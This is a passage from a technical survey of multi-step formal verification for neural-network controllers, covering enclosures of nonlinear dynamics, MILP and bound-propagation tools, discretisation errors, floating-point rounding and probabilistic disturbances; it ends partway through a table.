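OvertPoly then combines the bounds on the two functions. For a sum, it adds the lower values together and the upper values together. For a difference, it subtracts the second function's upper value from the first's lower value to get the lower bound, and the second's lower value from the first's upper value to get the upper bound. For a product, it finds the lowest and highest value of each factor in a grid cell, multiplies them in all four combinations, and keeps the smallest and largest results. A grid point on the border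 of several cells takes the loosest of their bounds.

Finally, OvertPoly divides each rectangular cell into triangles, or into tetrahedra when there are three variables, and interpolates linearly between the corners. The polyhedral enclosure is the space between the resulting lower and upper surfaces. A rectangle can be cut along either diagonal, and by definition, the true function must stay between the surfaces for either cut.

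The rule for products is sound but crude, because it ignores the slope of both factors inside a cell. For xy on the unit square, the largest gaps are:

| Cells along each side | OvertPoly's basic product rule | McCormick bounds in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.0156 |

With the basic rule, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to cell width, and with McCormick bounds it shrinks with the square of the width. OvertPoly can therefore use McCormick's inequalities to tighten its bounds on products. On the first five steps of the car benchmark, this reduced the volume of the computed reachable set (all states that the car might be in) by 56% and raised the running time from about 20 to 24 seconds.

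### The encoding and its cost

To put the enclosure into a MILP, OvertPoly gives each grid point pⱼ a weight λⱼ of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. It also gives each triangle a 0/1 variable, of which only one may equal 1. A grid point can have a positive weight only if it is a corner of the chosen triangle. The remaining constraints are

```
(x₃, x₄) = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …
λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …  ≤  z  ≤  λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + …
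```

where Lⱼ and Uⱼ are the lower and upper values at pⱼ, and z stands for x₄ cos x₃. The weights fix the position inside the triangle, and the same weights then interpolate the bounds.

A grid of 16 by 16 points has 450 triangles and so needs 450 of these 0/1 variables. Numbering the triangles in binary reduces this to nine, the fewest bits that can distinguish 450 triangles, but it requires separate weights for every triangle. That makes 1,350 weights, three for each triangle, instead of 256. *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions* (2017) gives an encoding for any two-variable grid triangulation that would use 14 0/1 variables here and keep one weight per grid point.

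The binary numbering reduces time much less than it reduces the number of variables. It cut OvertPoly's time from 520 to 354 seconds on the cart and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the car. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the number of 0/1 variables is not the main cause of long solving times, which agrees with what Sidrane and colleagues found for OVERT.

They also compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, which passes OVERT's enclosures to a MILP solver. The last column shows how much larger OvertPoly's final reachable set was than OVERTVerify's.

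| System | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | Extra volume with OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 12.3 s | 110.9 s | 1.5% |
| Cart with rotating weight | 562 s | 984 s | 3.5% |
| Car | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | 59% |

OvertPoly was faster on three of the four systems, but its sets were looser on all of them. The cruise control result is weak evidence about the enclosures, because OvertPoly also omits from each calculation the equations that do not affect it. Without this shortcut, OvertPoly took 186 seconds, longer than OVERTVerify. The car is a better test because it is the only one of the four systems whose equations multiply two different state variables.

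In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues later isolated the effect of splitting coupled terms. They bounded the car's motion with single linear functions, once treating x₄ cos x₃ and x₄ sin x₃ as whole surfaces and once splitting them into simpler operations. Splitting took about seven times as long (88 seconds against 12) but was more precise, producing a set 3.3 times smaller after 15 steps. This does not contradict the result of Boland and colleagues, because OvertPoly's whole surface is not the best possible relaxation. It comes from rules for combining bounds, which also lose information.

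The tradeoff between running time and set size is sharper with more variables. On a six-variable aircraft model, OVERTVerify took more than three hours once a single query covered three steps. OvertPoly handled 20 steps within three hours, but its sets were by then several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's.

### Fitted models

A regression or a neural network fitted to data is not an enclosure, however accurate it is. The straight line that best fits x² on [0, 1] by least squares is x − 1/6. Its average error is zero, but it is 1/6 too low at both ends and 1/12 too high in the middle. A query that uses v = x − 1/6 in place of v = x² and requires v > 0.9 is UNSAT on this interval because the line never rises above 5/6, even though x² reaches 1.

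More data may shrink the errors, but it does not prove a limit on them. The largest error in a sample is no such limit either, since the sample may miss the worst point. What turns a fit into an enclosure is a proof that covers the whole region. In this example the error never exceeds 1/6 in either direction, so

x − 1/3 ≤ v ≤ x

is a sound pair of bounds. It is a little looser than the secant and tangent, which are 1/4 apart.

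Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, apply this idea with ReLU networks. They train a network N to imitate the equations of motion f, then use an SMT solver to search the region for a state where N and f differ by more than a chosen limit ε. If the solver finds one, they add it and nearby points to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, they model the system as N plus a disturbance of size at most ε.

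Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, extend the method, which Abate and colleagues defined for continuous time, to systems that move in steps. The model is then

x' = N(x) + d,  where each component of d is at most ε in size

The method is sound because the solver can always reproduce the true next state f(x) by choosing d = f(x) − N(x), which the limit on d allows. It is attractive because training can place the linear pieces where the function bends, while a regular grid grows exponentially as it becomes finer or gains dimensions. However, in a query over k steps, the solver has to handle k copies of this second network as well as k copies of the policy.

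Proving the limit is hard because the comparison involves the nonlinear function f itself. Abate and colleagues used SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic, which scale poorly. Mathiesen and colleagues prove the fitted model sound by enclosing the original equations in linear bounds. They divide the region into boxes and replace f in each box with its tangent plane plus an interval that provably contains the remaining error. Marabou can then check the network against these bounds. If it reports a violation that disappears when they evaluate the true f, they split the box and try again. They certified models of systems with up to seven dimensions this way.

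Every bound in this section also depends on the region for which it was computed. The pendulum's bounds hold for angles between −1.571 and 1.571. At θ = 2, the formula for the lower bound gives about 1.6, but the sine is 0.91, so the constraints would exclude the true motion. Restricting θ to the valid interval does not help if the real pendulum can leave it, because the query then omits every run in which the pendulum leaves. For the first step, the user supplies the range of initial states. For every later step, the verifier must first prove how far the system can have moved, then choose a region and build the next enclosure.

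## Carrying the bounds across many steps

A verifier can follow a system over many steps by repeating a one-step calculation. It bounds the policy and the motion on the set of initial states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and starts the next step from that set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* notes that this produces a sound sequence of reachable sets. If one set contains every state the system can be in at step t, and the calculation misses no successor, the next set contains every state it can be in at step t + 1. The sets can still become too large to be useful.

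### The wrapping effect

The usual shape for these sets is a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. The true set is seldom a box. Take a system with two state variables, x and y, whose state turns by 45 degrees around the origin at each step:

x' = (x − y)/√2

y' = (x + y)/√2

Initially, both variables lie between −1 and 1, so the states fill a square. After one step, the true set is the same square rotated by 45 degrees. The smallest box around it runs from −√2 to √2 in both directions, so its side is √2 times as long. The corners of this box, such as (√2, √2), are states that the system can't reach, but the next step rotates them too, and the side grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps, the true set has made a full turn and is the initial square again, while the box is 16 times as wide as that square and has 256 times its area.

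This growth is the wrapping effect, for which Sidrane and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Neumaier. It happens because the box discards the relationship between x and y. In the tilted square, x can be large only when y is small, but the box allows both to be large at once. Better enclosures would not help here, because the equations are linear and each one-step calculation is already exact.

A similar loss occurs within a single step if a tool analyzes the policy and the motion separately. The delivery robot starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and its policy's output u has the same range. The policy always outputs u = −x, but a tool that keeps only the two ranges must also allow x = 0.5 together with u = 0.5. With pushes of up to 0.4 metres, the tool computes an upper limit of 1.15 metres from the middle after one step, which is off the path, while the true limit is 0.65 metres. *Formal Methods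 in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) attributes the rapidly compounding errors of early tools to chaining separate analyses in this way.

### Concrete, symbolic and alternating sets

The concrete approach computes a new box after every step. With n state variables, it solves 2n optimisation problems per step to find the minimum and maximum of each variable. Each problem contains both the policy and the motion, which avoids the robot's false alarm. It is fast to solve because it contains only one copy of the policy. The resulting box discards all relations between variables and between time steps.

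Rounding and early stopping need care. A MILP solver that stops slightly short of the optimum reports the best value it has found and a proved bound on the optimum. Sidrane and colleagues use the proved bound, because a box based on the best value found could be slightly too small.

The symbolic approach puts k steps into one query and computes a box only at the end. For the rotating square, the constraints imply that x₈ = x₀ and y₈ = y₀, so the solver returns the initial square. But the query must contain k copies of the policy and of the enclosures, which slowed OVERTVerify so much on the aircraft model.

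OVERT alternates between the two. It computes concrete boxes for most steps, but every few steps it runs a symbolic query over all the steps since the last symbolic result, then continues from the tighter box.

| Approach | What carries over | Copies of the policy in the largest query |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Each variable's limits | 1 |
| Symbolic over k steps | All relations between variables and steps | k |
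| Alternating, in blocks of m steps | All relations within a block, and only limits between blocks | m |

Sidrane and colleagues tested this on a pendulum with a horizon of 25 steps, using symbolic queries at steps 10, 20 and 25. With the larger of two policies, the concrete approach took less than four minutes, but its sets were too loose to prove that the pendulum stays above the required angle. Alternation proved it in just under 12 minutes.

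With the smaller policy, NNV, a tool that computes a new set at every step, ran for 483 seconds and failed, while OVERT succeeded in 99 seconds. Over the first 20 steps, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. They then grew to around a million units across and appeared to stop containing the true states, probably because of numerical errors. Extremely loose bounds can therefore make an analysis unsound as well as imprecise.

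Alternation made little difference for adaptive cruise control, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the system itself. It also helped less with the cart and the car, partly because those queries grew so large that the verifier had to compute a box every five steps. The benefit also depends on which steps get a box. The bounds on the rotating square lose no precision with a box every second step, because a square turned by 90 degrees fits its box exactly. With a box every third step, each new box is √2 times as wide as the last.

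Other papers describe the same tradeoff under different names. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) contrasts "one-shot" verification over the whole horizon with a chain of short queries that each end in a box. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) likewise finds that symbolic sets are tighter but take more computation. Shapes more flexible than boxes can represent the reachable sets exactly, but in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact sets grows with the number of unstable neurons (those that can be either active or inactive) across all time steps. The paper's approximate version loosens the neurons that should matter least.

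If the only aim is to rule out bad states, the verifier can skip computing the final box and put the bad states directly into the symbolic query, as in the unrolled queries described earlier. For the largest cart policy, this cut OVERT's time from more than 18 hours to less than nine minutes. However, with explicit sets, the verifier can answer further questions without another query.

### The domain condition

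Even a purely symbolic query needs concrete sets first, because each enclosure holds only on the region the verifier built it for. Let Dₜ be the region of the enclosure used at step t. The proof is sound only if Dₜ contains every state the reference model can be in at step t, a requirement called the domain condition.

OVERT works forward from the set of initial states. It builds an enclosure on that set and uses it to compute a box for step 1, then builds the next enclosure on that box to compute a box for step 2, and so on. The symbolic query uses these enclosures. Wider boxes lead to looser enclosures, so the wrapping effect still makes the query somewhat less precise.

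A common error is to pick a region by judgement and add it to the query as a hard constraint. As with the pendulum's angle, this excludes every run that leaves the region, so the solver may return UNSAT only because the dangerous runs are missing.

The delivery robot example needs no enclosure, but it illustrates the effect. With pushes of up to 0.6 metres, the robot leaves the path by way of x₁ = 0.85. Adding the constraint |x₁| ≤ 0.8 lowers the largest possible x₂ to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 1, which still counts as safe, so the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT. The constraint removes only the runs in which |x₁| is between 0.8 and 0.85 metres, but these include every run that leaves the path. The vacuity check described earlier does not catch the mistake, because many safe runs remain.

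An encoding can also impose the constraint implicitly. In OvertPoly, Akinwande and colleagues encode each state as a weighted average of grid points, so the solver cannot choose a state outside the grid. This is harmless if the grid covers a box that provably contains every reachable state, but if the grid is too small, the encoding excludes runs that leave it, without warning.

To use a chosen region safely, the verifier has to prove that the system stays inside it. At each step, it can check whether a run that has stayed inside the regions so far can leave the next one. The enclosures are valid up to that point, so an UNSAT result rules out an exit. For the robot, the result is SAT because x₁ can be 0.85, so the engineer has to widen the region.

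### CLIPPER

MILP queries take longer as policies grow, and the encodings in OVERTVerify and OvertPoly work only for ReLU networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al., September 2026) presents CLIPPER, which instead adapts α,β-CROWN's method of linear bounds and case splits.

This method needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each function on a box, but an enclosure has many pieces, so CLIPPER relaxes the enclosure to a single pair of linear bounds. For the lower bound, it chooses a slope and raises a line (or a plane, with several variables) with that slope as far as it can without passing above the enclosure's lower value at any grid point. Since the enclosure is linear between neighbouring grid points, the line stays below it everywhere. For the upper bound, CLIPPER lowers a line towards the enclosure's upper values in the same way. Every slope gives a sound bound,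 so CLIPPER can adjust the slopes numerically to tighten the result.

The two-piece enclosure of x² on [0, 1] from the previous section has lower values of −0.0625, 0.1875 and 0.9375 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. With a slope of 1, the relaxed bounds are

x − 0.3125 ≤ v ≤ x

These are much looser than the original pieces. But if CLIPPER splits the interval at 0.5 and chooses a new slope for each half, it recovers both pieces exactly.

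CLIPPER then combines these bounds with similar bounds for the policy's neurons. By default, it computes a box at every step. If a box is too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER carries the linear bounds through all the steps up to that point. Each state variable then lies between two linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves relations that separate boxes would lose. For the rotating square, both bounds on x₈ would be x₀.

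If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate which split would help most. Splitting a state variable's range adds a hard constraint such as x₃ ≤ 0.5 to one subproblem, which is sound because a second subproblem covers x₃ ≥ 0.5. Each subproblem needs its own enclosures for later steps, because bounds computed for one do not hold for runs covered by the other.

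Multi-step verification can split states in the middle of a run, while ordinary network verification can split only the input and the neurons. With 96 subproblems in each case, splitting mid-run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states, but took 15 to 25% longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, an annual competition for verification tools. They converted the problems to discrete time steps and ran every tool on the same equations. The table gives times in seconds, and a dash means the tool reached no conclusion. An asterisk marks four problems whose properties do not appear to hold, and their times cover only the computation of the reachable sets.

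| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Cart 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| Cart 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| Cart 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
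| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |

CLIPPER solved ten of the twelve problems, CORA eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. The MILP tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, each solved four and do not support the other eight, seven of which have policies with smooth activation functions. On the four they support, CLIPPER was 3.5 to about 1,000 times faster than either.

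These totals count the four starred problems as solved whenever a tool produced reachable sets. Among the eight properties that hold, CLIPPER proved six, CORA five, immrax and the MILP tools three each, and CROWN-Reach one. CLIPPER's one-proof lead over CORA comes from attitude control.

CORA was faster on the car and on both navigation problems. In all three, the vehicle's turning rotates the reachable set, so CLIPPER's boxes are subject to the wrapping effect. CORA uses zonotopes, shapes with parallel opposite sides that can tilt with the set. Akinwande and colleagues think this probably explains CORA's advantage, since CLIPPER has to split more to compensate for its boxes.

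No tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft. The quadrotor has 12 state variables and 50 steps. The spacecraft has only four variables and its equations of motion are linear, so neither the size of the system nor the difficulty of enclosing its dynamics explains the failure there.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems. The policies are small, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the dynamics. In an initial pass over the car problem, only seven of the policy's 500 neurons were unstable. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well neuron splitting would work with much larger policies.

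### Joining forward and backward analysis

A verifier can also shorten the forward calculation by working backward from the bad states or the goal. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) split the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps, and compare the resulting sets at the step where the two calculations meet.

For the delivery robot with pushes of up to 0.55 metres, a two-step proof can combine one forward step with one backward step. The forward step bounds the robot's distance from the middle at 0.8 metres after one move. The backward step gives the positions from which the robot could leave the path on its next move, which are those where 0.5|x| + 0.55 > 1, or |x| > 0.9. The robot cannot reach any of these positions in one move, so it is safe for two steps.

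To prove that the system avoids bad states, the backward set must contain every state from which some disturbance could lead to a bad state. It may also contain other states. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the backward set must contain only states from which every disturbance leads to the goal, though it may leave some of them out. In calm weather, with pushes of up to 0.1 metres, a robot within 0.4 metres of the middle is sure to reach the goal of being within 0.3 metres on the next step. The robot is at most 0.35 metres away after one step, so it reaches the goal by step two.

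Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis by OvertPoly, using policies they had trained. On the car, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster for a single property, although it analyzed only the last three of 50 steps backward. It needs separate backward runs for avoiding bad states and for reaching a goal, while one forward run covers both, so it was about 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the car when both properties were checked. On the cart, where forward analysis took two or three seconds, FABRIC was 2.7 to 5.5 times slower. On attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster for avoiding bad states but slower for reaching the goal, and it took about twice as long as forward analysis to check both.

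The domain condition is harder to meet when working backward, because no earlier box limits where the system can be. FABRIC starts by building enclosures over a large operating domain D. It then computes which states in D could lead to the target, shrinks the region to those states, and repeats the calculation with tighter enclosures. On attitude control, this made the backward set about 200 times smaller.

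However, the query includes D as a hard constraint, and Akinwande and colleagues assume that D contains the region where they expect the system to remain. If the system can leave D during the last B steps and then reach a bad state, the backward set does not include that run. The forward calculation stops at step F, so it cannot reveal the run either. A sound proof therefore needs a separate argument that the system stays inside D until the end.

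## Time steps, delays and rounding

The queries described so far model motion as a series of discrete steps. A real vehicle moves continuously, while its computer reads the sensors and changes the action only at intervals. The step equation is therefore usually an approximation, and it leaves out whatever happens between two readings. Signal delays and rounding in the computer's arithmetic add further errors.

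### The Euler step and its remainder

Physics usually gives the rate at which a state changes, written dx/dt = f(x, u). Suppose that the action u stays constant during a step of length h. Taylor's theorem then gives, for each state variable,

x(t + h) = x(t) + h·f(x(t), u) + r,  where r = (h²/2)·x″(s)

Here x″ is the second derivative of x, and s is some moment during the step. The forward Euler method drops the remainder r. If |x″| is at most M throughout the step, the error is at most Mh²/2.

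Take a vehicle that accelerates at 3 m/s², with steps of 0.1 seconds. If p is its position and v its speed, the Euler equations are

p' = p + 0.1v

v' = v + 0.3

The Euler model gives the exact speed, but its position falls short by ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 0.015 metres at every step. After 50 steps from rest, the vehicle has travelled 37.5 metres, while the model gives 36.75. If there is a wall 37 metres ahead, the solver returns UNSAT even though the real vehicle hits the wall. During braking, the model instead places the vehicle too far forward, which is conservative for a wall in front but not for traffic behind.

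To make the encoding sound again, the query can keep r as an unknown:

p' = p + 0.1v + r,  −0.015 ≤ r ≤ 0.015

This covers any acceleration of up to 3 m/s² in either direction. If the vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s², its position after 50 steps can now be anywhere from 36 to 37.5 metres, so the solver finds the collision. In the general step equation that Akinwande and colleagues use, r can be part of the bounded disturbance, which here would range from −0.15 to 0.15 m/s.

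The bound M has to hold throughout the step, including at states that don't appear in the query. To find such a bound, the verifier can choose a box B around the current reachable set. It then checks that starting from any state in that set and moving at any rate of change that f can have in B, for any time up to h, ends inside B. If so, the motion can't leave B during the step, and the largest magnitude of x″ on B is a valid M.

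The remainder can be much larger than the errors from enclosing the dynamics. In an example by Sidrane and colleagues, the pendulum's angle and angular velocity start between −1 and 1, and the torque is between −2 and 2. The angular acceleration, 2 sin θ + 8u, can reach nearly 18 in magnitude, so the angle computed by Euler's method can be off by up to about 0.09 radians, or 5 degrees, after one step.

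Most of this error is predictable from the angle and the torque. Keeping one more term of the Taylor series gives

θ' = θ + 0.1ω + 0.01v + 0.04u + r

where v is now the auxiliary variable that stands for sin θ. The query already contains v, so the extra term needs no new enclosure, and the remaining error is less than 0.001 radians. The equation for ω needs a remainder too, of up to 0.028.

Halving the step length h also halves the vehicle's total error, because it divides each remainder by four but doubles the number of steps. If the policy still acts every 0.1 seconds, two shorter steps can use the same action, so the query needs no extra copies of the network.

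Published papers often omit the remainder because they treat the Euler equations as the system itself. Sidrane and colleagues do this for the pendulum, the cart, the car and adaptive cruise control. They do not compare OVERT with continuous-time tools because they call a continuous system and its discretised version "fundamentally different, and not directly comparable". Akinwande and colleagues also use Euler steps in the ARCH-COMP comparison, following the organisers' guidelines. These proofs concern the discretised equations, so applying one to a physical pendulum requires a separate bound on the remainder.

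### Behaviour between samples

Even an exact step equation gives the state only at the sampled times. At 30 m/s with steps of 0.05 seconds, a vehicle moves 1.5 metres between samples. A barrier one metre thick can fit between two samples, so the query might allow a run in which the vehicle passes through the barrier without being in a bad state at any sampled time.

A margin around the barrier solves this. Every moment is within half a time step h of some sample, so a vehicle with top speed V is never more than Vh/2 from a sampled position, which is 0.75 metres here. If the query counts every position within 0.75 metres of the barrier as bad, an UNSAT result also rules out collisions between samples.

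The margin causes a false alarm when a vehicle safely stops half a metre away. Making the margin depend on the vehicle's current speed v can reduce such alarms. A margin of 0.025v plus a small allowance for acceleration is still linear.

Goal regions need no margin. A vehicle that is inside the region at a sample has reached the goal. If it only passes through between samples, the query misses that success, but this leads to no false proof.

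### Enclosing the flow itself

Continuous-time tools avoid both problems by computing sets that contain the motion at every instant of a step. Many use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that contains the remaining error. For the accelerating vehicle, the polynomial is p + vt + 1.5t² for t from 0 to 0.1, and the error interval is zero. Akinwande and colleagues list POLAR as based on Taylor models and CORA as based on polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose sides can curve.

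These representations are hard to encode in an SMT or MILP query because their polynomials multiply unknowns, such as v and t. The verifier would have to enclose each polynomial in linear pieces, which adds error and 0/1 variables. An ordinary zonotope needs only linear constraints, but a zonotope computed for one step encloses the states the system can reach and doesn't record which earlier state and action led to each. A query given only this set would lose the relations between steps that make unrolling precise.

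The mismatch also affects the policy. Akinwande and colleagues note that tools such as CORA and POLAR represent the network in the same form as the motion, which keeps the two connected but rules out the methods that ordinary network verifiers use. A continuous-time tool can still compute the region and remainder bound that a MILP query needs for each step, because both enter the query as plain numbers.

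### Delays, held actions and uneven steps

The delivery robot's equation assumes that the policy sees the current position. Suppose instead that each reading is one step old. The policy then outputs u = −xₜ₋₁, and the motion is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

With pushes of up to 0.4 metres and no delay, the robot always stays within 0.8 metres of the middle. With the delay, it can leave the path in three steps. If it has been standing at −0.5, three pushes of 0.4 take it to 0.15, 0.8 and then 1.125. The policy moves the robot further to the right on the second step because the policy is still responding to the old position on the left.

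To cover such a delay, the query must treat the previous reading as part of the state. The initial states must then include every reading that could still be on its way when the run begins. If the delay can vary between zero and one step, the solver can choose any position the robot passed through during that time.

Actions can arrive late too. A controller normally holds its last action until a new one takes effect. Suppose that a vehicle has been accelerating at 3 m/s² and the policy now orders braking at 3 m/s², but the brakes respond after an unknown delay d of up to 0.05 seconds. Over a step of 0.1 seconds,

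v' = v + 3d − 3(0.1 − d) = v − 0.3 + 6d

The speed may therefore fall by 0.3 m/s or not at all. This equation is linear only because both accelerations are fixed numbers. If the policy outputs them, the delay multiplies an unknown, and the query needs an enclosure of that product, such as McCormick's.

The same applies to the length of the step. If a busy computer takes between 0.09 and 0.11 seconds per step, the distance travelled is hv, the product of an unknown step length h and an unknown speed v. With speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, McCormick's bounds are at most 0.05 metres from the true product. A simpler encoding fixes h at 0.1 seconds and adds an error of up to 0.3 metres. This is also sound, but it allows an error of 0.3 metres even at 20 m/s, where the true maximum is 0.2 metres.

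### Rounding in the policy

Solvers normally treat the policy as a function of exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and round after almost every operation. Suppose that someone rewrites the delivery robot's policy as

u = 10⁸ − ReLU(x + 10⁸)

In exact arithmetic, this still equals −x everywhere on the path, so the safety proof for pushes of up to 0.4 metres holds. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. When x is between −4 and 4, the computer rounds x + 10⁸ to 10⁸, and the policy outputs 0. The robot therefore never corrects its position, and two pushes can take it from 0.5 to 1.3 metres.

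Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used a similar trick against a formally verified program for image classifiers. The program certifies that no image within a given distance of the original changes the network's answer. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic. A similar change using a constant of four million, on a network trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

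In the unmodified networks, the search found no false certificates at the standard distances, only at distances of about two millionths or less. Rounding may therefore make little difference to a normally trained policy, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish such a policy from a sabotaged one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* had already shown in 2020 how to find such errors in two verifiers, and Szász and colleagues later proved that the problem also affects verifiers that carefully control rounding.

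Murray's remedy is to prove a limit D on how far rounding can move the network's outputs. A multi-step query could use such a limit in the same way as the Euler remainder:

u = N(x) + d,  −D ≤ d ≤ D

where N is the network in exact arithmetic. Each copy of the policy needs its own d, because the rounding error depends on the input. For the delivery robot, which moves by half of u, this has the same effect as increasing the largest push by D/2. Murray's limit holds for standard floating-point rounding and for activations such as ReLU that add no rounding error. It does not yet cover hardware that merges operations or uses its own reduced-precision arithmetic.

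Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% and incorrect ones on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. One property tested was that SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. This is true in exact arithmetic but fails in 32-bit arithmetic, where the function gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

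### Checking the solver's answer

Most network verifiers also use floating-point numbers, so rounding can cause a false UNSAT even when the query is correct. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded penalties for at least one tool on SoundnessBench cases that have a real violation. Marabou's certificates do not fully remove the problem because its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.

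Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, extend Marabou to write its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program, Carcara, then checks them with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Their example is a network with three inputs a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(2b + c) − ReLU(a − b)

The query is whether the output can be −2 or less. The proof considers two cases: the output is at least 0 when the second ReLU is inactive, and equals 3b + c − a, which is at least −1, when it is active. Each case has its own set of weights for deriving a contradiction, and a further step proves that the two cases cover every possibility. For a multi-step query, the proof would have to cover the cases in every copy of the policy and in the environment.

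More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. For the one query that PICID answered wrongly, the proof marked the steps that might have caused the error. When Marabou cannot confirm a set of weights, PICID leaves a labelled gap in the proof, which another solver can try to fill. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that solvers export their weights as exact fractions, so that the checker introduces no rounding error. Proof size is another obstacle, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary steps.

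Checkers and proof formats can also have faults. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to build formally verified checkers for general-purpose solvers and found soundness defects in three existing checkers. Four solvers, including Z3, wrongly reported UNSAT, and a fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given.

That last fault matters for environment models because solvers usually simplify a query before solving it, and PICID's proofs do not cover this preprocessing. If a bug there dropped a remainder term or narrowed a disturbance set, the proof could pass every check without establishing anything about the original query.

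## Random disturbances as sets or as probabilities

In the queries described so far, every gust, delay and rounding error is an unknown within fixed limits, and the solver may pick the worst value at each step. But many disturbances are random, and a possible violation may still be very unlikely. A verifier can therefore model a disturbance either as a set of possible values or as a probability distribution over them.

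### Two questions about the same wind

A nondeterministic model, like those in the earlier queries, specifies only a set of possible disturbances, and the verifier checks whether any sequence of values from that set leads to a bad state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) states the corresponding safety requirement for continuous time. The system must stay out of the failure set at every moment up to the horizon, for every disturbance signal and every signal of errors in the estimated state. These signals include steady, alternating and adversarial ones.

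A probabilistic model adds a distribution over the disturbances. The requirement is then that, from every allowed initial state,

P(the run reaches a bad state within k steps) ≤ p

for some small number p. The initial state usually remains a worst-case choice.

The delivery robot shows the difference. Suppose that it starts at x₀ = 0.5 and that each push w is uniform on [−0.6, 0.6], meaning that all values in this range are equally likely. After two steps,

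x₂ = 0.125 + 0.5w₀ + w₁

so the robot is off the path if 0.5w₀ + w₁ > 0.875. The sum can reach 0.9, so the solver returns SAT, as before. To find the probability of a violation, picture all pairs (w₀, w₁) as a square with sides of 1.2 and an area of 1.44. The violating pairs fill a triangle in one corner, with short sides of 0.05 and 0.025 and an area of 0.000625. If the pushes are independent, the probability is 0.000625/1.44, or about 0.00043, which is one run in 2,300.

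The solver only has to find one point in the triangle, but computing the probability requires the triangle's area. Measuring the violating region is much harder with a longer horizon and a real network, because the region can consist of a huge number of pieces in many dimensions. Marzari and colleagues note that even for a single decision, exactly enumerating a network's unsafe inputs is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Sound probabilistic methods therefore usually compute an upper bound on the probability.

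### Independence is an assumption

Real gusts often last longer than one time step. Suppose that the wind picks one push at random and repeats it throughout the run. The robot is then off the path at step two if 1.5w > 0.875, or w > 0.583, which has a probability of 0.0139. This is 32 times the probability for independent pushes, although each push on its own has exactly the same distribution as before. Changing the distribution within the same limits can matter even more:

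| Behaviour of the pushes | Probability of a violation by step two |
|---|---|
| Independent, uniform on [−0.6, 0.6] | 0.00043 |
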